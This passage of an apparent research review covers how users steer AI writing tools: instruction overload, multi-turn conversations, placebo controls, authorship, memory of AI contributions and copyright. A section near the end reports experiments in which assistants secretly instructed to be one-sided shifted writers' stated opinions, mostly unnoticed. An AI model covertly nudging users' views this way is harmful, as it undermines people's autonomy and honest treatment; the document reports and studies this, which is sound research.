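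After excluding combinations that were impossible to satisfy, Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent. But users don't check their lists for contradictions. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random, without removing the ones that clashed. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly produced JSON, a data format for computer programs, which made it impossible to follow four of the other seven instructions, including those for a heading and all-lowercase text.

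Some instructions interfered with each other even when a model could have followed both. About 12% of the compatible pairs failed together significantly more often than expected from their separate success rates. For example, the model never included both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same response.

GPT-5-mini kept about as many instructions from lists of 20 as from lists of five. It kept 84.5% of the instructions in lists of five, or about 4.2, and 20% in lists of 20, or about 4.0. The 15 extra instructions didn't increase the total, and they displaced some of the original five. If the manager had started with her most important requests and then added minor ones, she could easily have ended up with a worse announcement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from keeping about 4.1 instructions to 12.1, so a longer list was still worthwhile with that model unless every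 instruction was essential.

Researchers have tested several remedies, with modest results:

- **Rewriting the list.** Anand and Chattaraj had a language model group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which should win in a conflict. In lists of eight to 20, this raised the share of instructions kept by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and three for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no reliable difference for Sonnet 4.6.
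- **Planning and checking.** Vasileva found that asking models to plan first did not help. Having them check and revise their work let them handle at most one or two more instructions before their success rate fell below half.
- **Trying again.** Taking the best of five attempts helped about as much as checking. It raised success by 22 to 24 percentage points at most, less than half the gain expected if each attempt had been independent. A model that failed a request once was likely to fail it again.
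- **Changing the layout.** Eliav compared bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables, and found that none was consistently best.

Another suggestion is to put the most important instructions first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier instructions, most strongly in lists of about 150 to 200, but they did not test whether reordering a real list improves the result. The evidence better supports shortening the list. The manager could drop any instruction the tool already follows by default and check the remaining drafts for the few requirements that must be met.

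### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often add one requirement after each reply, which gives them more frequent control than a single long request. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle requests made this way. They split complete requests for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

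Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received a request in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they did almost as well as with the original wording, so the drop came mainly from spreading the information over several turns.

The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept relying on it when new information arrived. Suppose the manager asks for an announcement and the tool writes one for customers. She then explains that it is for staff, and later that the Lisbon team should get the credit. The tool may keep patching the customer version when it should start again.

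Laban and colleagues tested having the user repeat every requirement in a final message, and having each new message repeat everything said so far. Both methods recovered some of the lost performance, but neither worked as well as giving the complete request at the start. A final restatement also depends on knowing when the user has given the last requirement.

The simulated users had fixed requirements from the start and revealed them on a set schedule. Real users can object to a bad guess, which might help the model recover sooner. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier, so performance may drop less with current ones. Training models to ask questions first, as CollabLLM does, addresses the same weakness.

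Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all their requirements and start a new one. The strong results with a single message support this advice, since a new conversation contains no early wrong answer for the model to build on. The advice also suits people who discover what they want by reacting to drafts. The manager may need to see three poor announcements to learn that she wants something "proud but not smug", but she can then include that in the first message of a new conversation.

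## Feeling in control of controls that do little

Some buttons for closing lift doors do nothing, as do some buttons at pedestrian crossings. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, mention both as everyday placebo controls that give people a sense of control. A placebo control could easily go unnoticed in an AI tool. A manager who moves a Warmth slider and gets a new draft may feel in control, even though she can't tell whether the slider changed the draft or the model would have written something different anyway.

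### How people come to feel that they caused something

*Who did it?* (Didion, Wolski and colleagues, 2024) describes two accounts of the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares that prediction with what the person then perceives. If the two match, she feels that she caused the result. If they don't, she attributes it to something else. The brain also compares the prediction with what she wants. For example, a user who can't think of any slider setting that would make an announcement "proud but not smug" feels a lack of control before she has moved a slider.

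The other account comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues. They think people infer that they caused an event when this seems plausible, which requires that they had a thought before the event, that the thought matched the event, and that the event had no other obvious cause. An AI system weakens the last condition because it is another obvious cause.

On either account, people can feel that they caused something they did not, because the brain relies on a match between what they expected and what happened. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment in which people mistook a computer's action for their own when the action matched what they had intended and came at about the right moment. In another experiment, people tended to claim correct outcomes as their own and blame the system for wrong ones. Users might therefore rate a tool that produces better results as giving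 them more control, even if it doesn't.

Besides asking for ratings, researchers can measure the sense of agency through temporal binding, the tendency to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter than it is. If a picture appears 450 milliseconds after a click and the person estimates 350, the binding score is 100 milliseconds. A higher score is supposed to indicate that the person felt more strongly, before reflecting on it, that they had caused the effect.

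### Ratings and timing can disagree

Didion and colleagues used both measures with 28 people editing AI-generated pictures of lions and human faces. In each of 48 rounds, participants clicked where they wanted a marked point, usually near the nose, to move. A new picture appeared after 200, 450 or 700 milliseconds. They then estimated the delay and rated how strongly they felt that they had created the picture.

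The researchers chose the clickable areas to control what people got. Sometimes the head simply turned, as requested. Sometimes it turned, but a lion became a fox or an adult became a child. In other rounds, the face came out distorted or the whole picture became abstract shapes and colours.

People rated the realistic pictures highest and the abstract ones lowest. The timing measure gave almost the opposite result, with the strongest binding for the abstract pictures. That binding was significantly stronger than for the distorted pictures or those where the subject changed, but not than for the realistic ones.

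Didion and colleagues point out that attention and arousal affect how people perceive time, so a startling picture might have shortened the perceived delay without affecting agency. Another possible explanation is that the immediate feeling of agency differs from the judgement people make on reflection. This seems less likely, because it is hard to see why anyone would feel most responsible for a picture in which a lion dissolved into blotches. The researchers also accept that choosing a delay from a fixed list was not ideal for measuring binding.

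The ratings of control also don't isolate what the control contributed. Participants made a single click inside a marked area in every round, yet their ratings varied greatly with the picture that followed. They may have been judging how much the new picture differed from the old one. A rating of control can therefore partly reflect whether the result met the user's expectations.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

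The best-known evidence that controls can satisfy people even when they do nothing comes from social media. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study in which people adjusted a feed. People were more satisfied when the feed had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, a slider labelled as controlling popularity raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale even when it only randomised the feed. People often blamed themselves when the posts did not match what they had asked for.

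Hsu and colleagues, whose team included Vaccaro, tested this claim on 762 people from a representative panel of American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds and then rated it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

- a feed in order of time, with no setting;
- a randomly ordered feed, with no setting;
- a working slider, with seven positions that each showed posts from a different band of popularity;
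- a sham slider, with seven positions that each showed a random seventh of the posts;
- a button that swapped the first two threads in the feed.

Both sliders started switched off, so people who never touched them saw the ordinary chronological feed. This let the researchers separate the effect of having a slider from that of using one, and test four explanations for the placebo effect.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
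|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who use a slider feel more in control and therefore like the feed more, even if the slider is a sham | Supported |
| Clicking | Pressing anything that visibly responds makes people like the feed more | Not supported: the swap button made no practical difference |
| Sovereignty | Having a slider makes people feel more in control and like the feed more, even if they never touch it | Not supported |
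| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more enjoyable because it is more varied | Not supported |

The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two versions was only 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and the random feed with no setting. The sham slider's effect was even smaller.

Only 28% of the people with the sham slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability that someone rated their control highly from 8% to 12%, and had a similarly small effect on satisfaction. If a slider pleases only the 28% who use it, their satisfaction would have to rise by about 3.5 points to raise the group's average by one point.

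Low use can't be the whole explanation, though. In follow-up experiments with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds, people used the sliders about twice as often, but average satisfaction was still no higher with the working slider than with no setting.

The original sham slider may not have been a true placebo. In Vaccaro and colleagues' study, people saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider showed them posts they would otherwise have missed. In the later study, participants could scroll to see more. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the difference between the results. A similar problem arises in prompt-writing studies, where people can get closer to a target picture just by making more attempts.

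The evidence for the expectations explanation is indirect. The researchers did not measure expectations, because asking people about them can change them. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

Separate research also suggests that beliefs matter more than the act of choosing. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing among identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. When it did, some participants already believed that the options were not identical. The researchers had expected a robust illusion.

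In follow-up experiments by Hsu and colleagues, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. The researchers think "I felt in control" may have meant different things to different people. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, and those who used it that they had. Researchers can't distinguish these meanings if they ask only whether people felt in control.

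### A little control can win acceptance

A control can also work but allow only very small adjustments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much of this limited control people need before they will rely on an imperfect algorithm. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. They could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

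In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, the researchers varied this limit among 816 people recruited online.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
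| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 2 percentiles persuaded almost as many of them to use it as letting them adjust by up to 10, even though 2 percentiles is small next to the model's average error of 17.5. People also adjusted the predictions less than they were allowed to. In the third study, people who could adjust predictions by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the model's predictions.

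These small controls helped because they led people to use the model, which was usually better than their own judgement. Tight limits also kept bad corrections small. In a second round of the third study, people who chose limited adjustment were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked their own method, but those randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment, whether or not they accepted the offer.

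Hsu and colleagues found that an unused slider did not make people like their feed more, whereas in these studies the offer of an adjustment alone changed what people chose. The situations differ in what people had to lose. Someone staking a bonus on a model that she knows makes mistakes has a reason to want a way out that someone scrolling through posts for a minute lacks. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect with human predictions. The share of people who accepted another person's predictions rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles.

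These findings don't justify giving a writing tool only token controls. The participants predicting test ranks had no information that the model lacked, whereas a manager steering an announcement knows what she wants and the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information of their own. A slider with a tiny range might persuade the manager to adopt the tool, but it wouldn't make the announcement credit the Lisbon team.

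### Believing that an AI is helping

People can also believe an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, falsely told people that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to help them do their best. In the second of two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, and afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it.

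This belief can persist even when people are warned that the system hurts performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, gave 64 people a letter-recognition task with and without a sham AI, and told about half of them that the AI had made earlier users perform worse. Both the warned and unwarned groups expected to do better with the AI. Participants' estimates of their score, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They actually gained only 7 milliseconds in speed and 0.7 percentage points in accuracy.

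In an online follow-up, people who had to show they understood the warning no longer expected to give more correct answers but still expected to be faster. Carefully describing a tool's limits can therefore reduce this bias without removing it.

Neither sham AI reliably changed workload ratings, so belief in a tool alone does not seem to make work feel easier. This gives slightly more reason to trust studies in which sliders greatly reduced reported effort. But people may expect different things from a slider they move themselves than from an AI that supposedly adapts in the background.

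### Ratings of control over generative AI

Studies from 2026 mostly record how much control people feel they have, without a sham comparison. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind tool that shows users its assumptions before it makes a picture, story or video. Users can answer its questions and edit a diagram of the planned content. Eight people from the researchers' institution tried it for 30 minutes and rated its effect from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. Ratings averaged 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control.

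The study had no comparison group, and the researchers treat the results as a source of hypotheses. A high average rating for control isn't enough to show that users got what they wanted. After choosing from the options the tool offered at each step, one participant did not know "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Ratings for ownership and authorship were lower and more varied, which suggests that people distinguish them from control.

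Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, surveyed a larger, nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. People who felt more able to shape the output also felt more in control and reported greater gains in what they could do. Steering may have produced those gains, but people who get good results may also conclude that they were in control, as in the experiment where people claimed the correct outcomes as their own. Because the survey relied on users' own reports, we can't tell from it which happened. Beacock (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, likewise warns that an immediate boost to perceived agency may not lead to material effects or lasting abilities.

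Even within a single study, people can mean different things by "control". In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of writing with AI, some participants felt in control because they chose when and how to ask for text. Others felt in control because they could keep to their usual way of writing, whatever the AI did. If both groups rated a tool 6 out of 7 for control, adding more settings might still please only the first group.

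Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, plan a four-week experiment that varies how much users can steer a writing assistant and whether the user or the system starts each interaction. It should show whether the feeling of control lasts beyond a first session. But it will measure users' sense of agency and how much they appreciate the AI's suggestions, not whether more steering brings the work closer to what they intended.

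### Comparing a working control with a sham one

Ratings of how much control people feel are useful when researchers are studying the feeling itself, for instance because it affects whether people keep using a tool, but they are weak evidence that the control works. A specific question such as "Did moving this slider make the draft warmer?" gives better evidence than "Did you feel in control?" because people can't answer it by thinking of their writing routine or of settings they never touched, though they can still be wrong.

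Researchers need to test a sham control as well as a working one to find out how much of the feeling of control is justified. Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham with nothing, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a working system with a sham. Their search of a large library of computing research found only four placebo-controlled studies.

A test of a Warmth slider could randomly assign writers to three versions of the same tool. One would have only a "try again" button that produces a new draft. Another would have a sham slider that does exactly what the button does. The last would have the working slider. Every version should take the same time to respond and allow the same number of drafts, so that the sliders don't win by offering more to choose from. Writers would state their goals beforehand, and judges who didn't know which version they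 had used would score the final drafts. The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Version | Felt control (1–7) | Match to the stated goal (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Try again" button | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Sham slider | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Working slider | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A study that compared only the working slider with the button would find a 2-point gain in felt control. But 1.5 of those points also appear with the sham, so they come from having something that looks like a control. The whole one-point gain in the match comes from the slider's effect on the text. With other figures, the slider might raise felt control just as much without improving the match.

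Most of the slider studies described earlier had no sham version, so expectation could account for a good deal of the control users reported. Blind scoring of the results avoids much of this problem because the judges don't share the user's hopes for the tool, but a hopeful user might still get better results by trying harder.

Researchers who use a sham control deceive participants, so they should tell them about it afterwards, as Kosch and colleagues did. A sham also works only when users can't easily check whether the control does anything. A writer might use a disconnected Warmth slider for ten minutes without noticing, but she would soon see that a disconnected Length slider wasn't halving her text. Researchers can test a Length slider by counting words instead.

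## Who users think wrote the result

A manager who has steered an announcement through ten drafts may think of it as her own work, even if her steering did little to shape it. Whether she is right depends on what authorship means. It could mean feeling that the announcement is hers (psychological ownership), remembering correctly which ideas and sentences came from her, claiming credit publicly by signing it, or having decided what it says.

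A person has a false sense of authorship when the ownership she feels or the credit she claims doesn't match what she decided. She might take credit for an idea that came from the tool, or credit the tool with an idea that was hers.

It is hard to measure what a person decided. Researchers often calculate the share of words that came from the AI, but someone who dictates every point to a chatbot may type few of the final words, and someone who paraphrases a chatbot's argument may type most of them while deciding very little.

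### What makes a text feel like one's own

People feel more ownership of an AI-written story when they write a longer prompt for it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 32 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Each person wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 for three others, using prompts of different lengths. The ownership score averages ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The overlap score compares the wording of the prompt with that of the story, where 100 means identical wording.

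| How people produced the story | Ownership (1–7) | Overlap (0–100) | Effort (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.96 | 2.9 | 1.56 | 5.1 minutes |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.95 | 35.7 | 3.44 | 4.2 minutes |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.65 | 46.1 | 3.94 | 8.4 minutes |
| Writing alone | 6.31 | 100 | 4.41 | 9.6 minutes |

The longer prompts contributed more to the stories. Of the 64 prompts with at least 50 words, 60 included details of the plot. Effort also rose with prompt length, but it can't fully explain people's sense of ownership, because they found writing the longest prompt about as much work as writing the story alone, yet felt far more ownership of the story they had written themselves.

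In a second experiment, with 34 people, Joshi and Vogel raised the minimum prompt length to 175 and then 200 words. Ownership stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, and overlap stayed at about 47. One participant complained that the model was "just washing away your work". People typed more, but no more of it reached the story, which fits the idea that ownership depends on contribution. The test is imperfect, though, because people also didn't rate the longer prompts as meaningfully harder work.

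Joshi and Vogel suggest nudging people towards longer prompts, for example by making them hold down the submit button for longer when a prompt is short. People who respond by adding plot details contribute more, but those who simply hold the button do extra work for the same story. A prompt nearly as long as the finished text also saves little time.

Users' sense of ownership can also rise while their share of the words falls. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with an AI that suggested the next sentence on request, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. On a 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Coaching did not prevent a loss of ownership. It is unclear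 whether coaching softened the loss, because each kind of help came with a different document, and people may feel closer to a letter about themselves than to a business proposal.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, also gave the tool a sample of their writing so that its suggestions would match their style. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher, even though the AI wrote 5 percentage points more of their text. They reported about the same workload, and the texts received similar quality ratings. So they didn't feel more ownership because they had written a larger share of the text or put more effort into writing it. Supplying the style is a contribution of a sort, but a tool that imitates the manager's voice could also make her feel that she had written an argument she had never thought of.

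Some of the gain may come from users believing that the tool has learned their style. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, told 30 people that an AI had adapted to their writing, but adapted it for only half of them. The two halves did not reliably differ in how much they felt the AI's texts were their own, though a study this small could have missed a real difference. Zhang and colleagues could have checked for the same effect by collecting writing samples from everyone but using only some people's samples.

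In a 60-person experiment on writing emails and stories, reported in *Whodunit?* (Sharma and Mehler, 2025), people felt more ownership when they began the text themselves than when the AI wrote the first draft. They often felt more creative and confident too. A first draft usually settles what a text covers, so some of this ownership probably reflects a real contribution. But starting from a blank page is also more work, which may itself increase ownership, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of contribution from that of effort.

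Lower ownership may make people feel less responsible for a text. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less in control, invested less of themselves in the text and felt they knew it less well. They also felt less ownership, which statistically accounted for their lower sense of responsibility.

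The lower sense of ownership may have been accurate, since the assistant did some of the work. The lower sense of responsibility is more worrying, because a manager who sends out an announcement must answer for its mistakes whoever wrote them. But the researchers varied the use of AI, not people's sense of ownership, so their result doesn't show that increasing that sense, for instance by imitating the manager's style, would make her check the text more carefully.

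People also disagree about which contributions make a text theirs. In interviews with 18 writers for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, non-professionals tended to feel they owned a text if the ideas were theirs, while professionals cared more about the wording. Others judged by effort, and one wanted to be able to say "that I sweated it out". The title comes from a participant's story about a 1950s pancake mix that needed only water. Buyers felt they were cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg, even though the mix didn't need one.

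Each writer used one of three interfaces to the same text generator: a chat window, a panel of menus and sliders, or a button with a magic quill. The menus and sliders did nothing. Some writers still felt more in control with them, while others noticed the controls had no effect. Writers with the chat window talked more about ideas, although the chatbot, like the other two versions, could only continue their text. With six people per interface, these are only impressions, but they suggest the look of a tool can affect what its users count as their own contribution.

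### Signing what the AI wrote

People often sign text that they don't feel is theirs. In a study by Draxler and colleagues, 30 participants each posted four postcards to a website, all from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants edited up to 30 words of one AI postcard, chose another from a set of three and posted the last unchanged. On average, they felt that each of the three belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field.

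Participants' sense of who had written the postcards matched the AI's contribution fairly well, but the credit they claimed did not. Finer control didn't clearly change this. Editing a postcard made people feel more in control than choosing or accepting one did, but it did not reliably increase their sense of ownership or change how often they named the AI.

Much of the failure to mention the AI may be due to the blank author field. In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. The menu may not explain the whole increase, because nobody in this study could edit the text, and everyone also received a postcard supposedly from a human ghostwriter called Sasha.

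Participants credited Sasha more often than the AI (79 of the 96) and felt less ownership of Sasha's postcard, although an AI had written both. Many saw the AI as a tool, and one said that "we don't mark that we used Word". Seeing a text as the AI's correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming the AI as an author.

Crediting only a person for text that AI helped write isn't always misleading. The name on a postcard normally shows who sent it, and a manager's name under an announcement shows her staff who is responsible for it. A teacher, however, expects the name on a student's essay to show who wrote it. People can also disclose their use of AI without listing it as an author. Draxler and colleagues note that *Nature* discourages researchers from listing AI tools as authors but recommends mentioning them in the methods section.

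### Remembering whose idea it was

To credit an AI properly, people must first remember what it did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people each produce 40 brief ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then a sentence about each idea. Half of the ideas and half of the sentences came from a chatbot. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the follow-up would test their memory.

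| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the AI's ideas into their own words, they claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own. They had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been more accurate. They also attributed to the AI about 36% of their own ideas that it had put into words.

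One likely reason is that they judged the idea by the wording. They saw only the sentence, and 58% said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. Those clues point to the right answer only when the idea and the sentence have the same source. The 79.3% for ideas and sentences that both came from the AI may therefore reflect guessing more than memory.

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, at around 80 out of 100.

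People can more easily mix up who wrote what when they produce forty small ideas in little more than an hour than when they write a single announcement that matters to them. But fine-grained tools encourage the kind of mixture of human and AI work that people remembered worst. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, each suggestion appeared in grey and turned black when the writer accepted it, so the finished draft looked as if one person had typed it all.

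An editor could instead record which words came from the AI. This would help the manager with sentences she had pasted in, but it would miss ideas she had read in a suggestion and then written up herself. In the experiment, participants' memory failed most often in such cases.

### Suggestions that change what people say

A writing assistant can also influence what people believe as they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others used an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

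These writers had fine control over the wording. They could accept a suggestion one word at a time, ask for another or ignore it, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. Even so, judges found that people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

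Some people may have accepted whatever text let them finish the task. The effect was largest among those who wrote quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences. Participants' stated opinions also changed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

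Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. People who already agreed with the assistant were somewhat more likely to think it had influenced them (34%), perhaps because they accepted more of its text.

Jakesch and colleagues did not record people's opinions before they started writing, but some of the same researchers did so in a later study. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, they measured the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. People who then wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference.

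In another experiment in the same study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given slanted AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, so a record of accepted text would not show the AI's influence on them. People who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so new information doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

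The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided and measured opinions only soon after the writing. An ordinary assistant may be less one-sided, and the shift in opinion may fade. But the experiments do separate control over words from control over content. People decided which suggested words to accept, while the researchers' hidden instructions determined which arguments they saw.

If a writer's opinion shifts as she writes, whether the post matches her intent depends on when that intent is measured. The same is true of sliders that suggest changes she hadn't thought of. The shift here is troubling because every suggestion leaned the same way and most people didn't notice, not because changing one's mind while writing is a fault in itself.

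### Copyright as a test of control

Copyright law has a standard of authorship that doesn't depend on whether users feel they wrote the result. In the United States, it protects only work by human authors, so the Copyright Office has had to decide how much control over an AI's output makes a user its author.

In its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone did not give users of the tools then generally available enough control to count as the output's authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the AI system determines how they are expressed. One of the Office's examples was a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the system supplied those details.

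The Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system produces them. Vafa and colleagues' picture-matching experiment raised a similar doubt about repeated attempts. The Office also gave no weight to time or effort, unlike the writers who felt they owned a text because they had worked hard on it.

Jason Allen said he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. When he applied to register the picture, the US Copyright Office asked him to give up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office rejected his application. In September 2024 he sued, in Allen v. Perlmutter, arguing that his prompts had carried out his own creative vision.

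In January 2025, however, the US Copyright Office registered an image made through many small edits, *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke. Keirsey generated a picture, then selected one region after another and had the model redraw each, making about 35 edits. The Office refused the application at first but accepted it after seeing a recording of the process. The registration covers how Keirsey selected, coordinated and arranged the AI-generated parts, but not the parts themselves.

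The difference between these two decisions supports the view that local editing is a form of control, because Keirsey decided what went where. But the legal test is narrower than the question of whose work something is. Ideas don't count under the test, though many of the non-professional writers considered them their main contribution. Whether the picture matches what its maker wanted doesn't count either, so Allen might have got exactly the image he had in mind, after rejecting hundreds of others, and still have failed.

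The Copyright Office based its view of prompts on the technology available at the time and accepted that more controllable tools might lead to a different conclusion. By its reasoning, someone registering a picture made with a better model would have to show which parts of the image her prompts had determined, however many prompts she had written.
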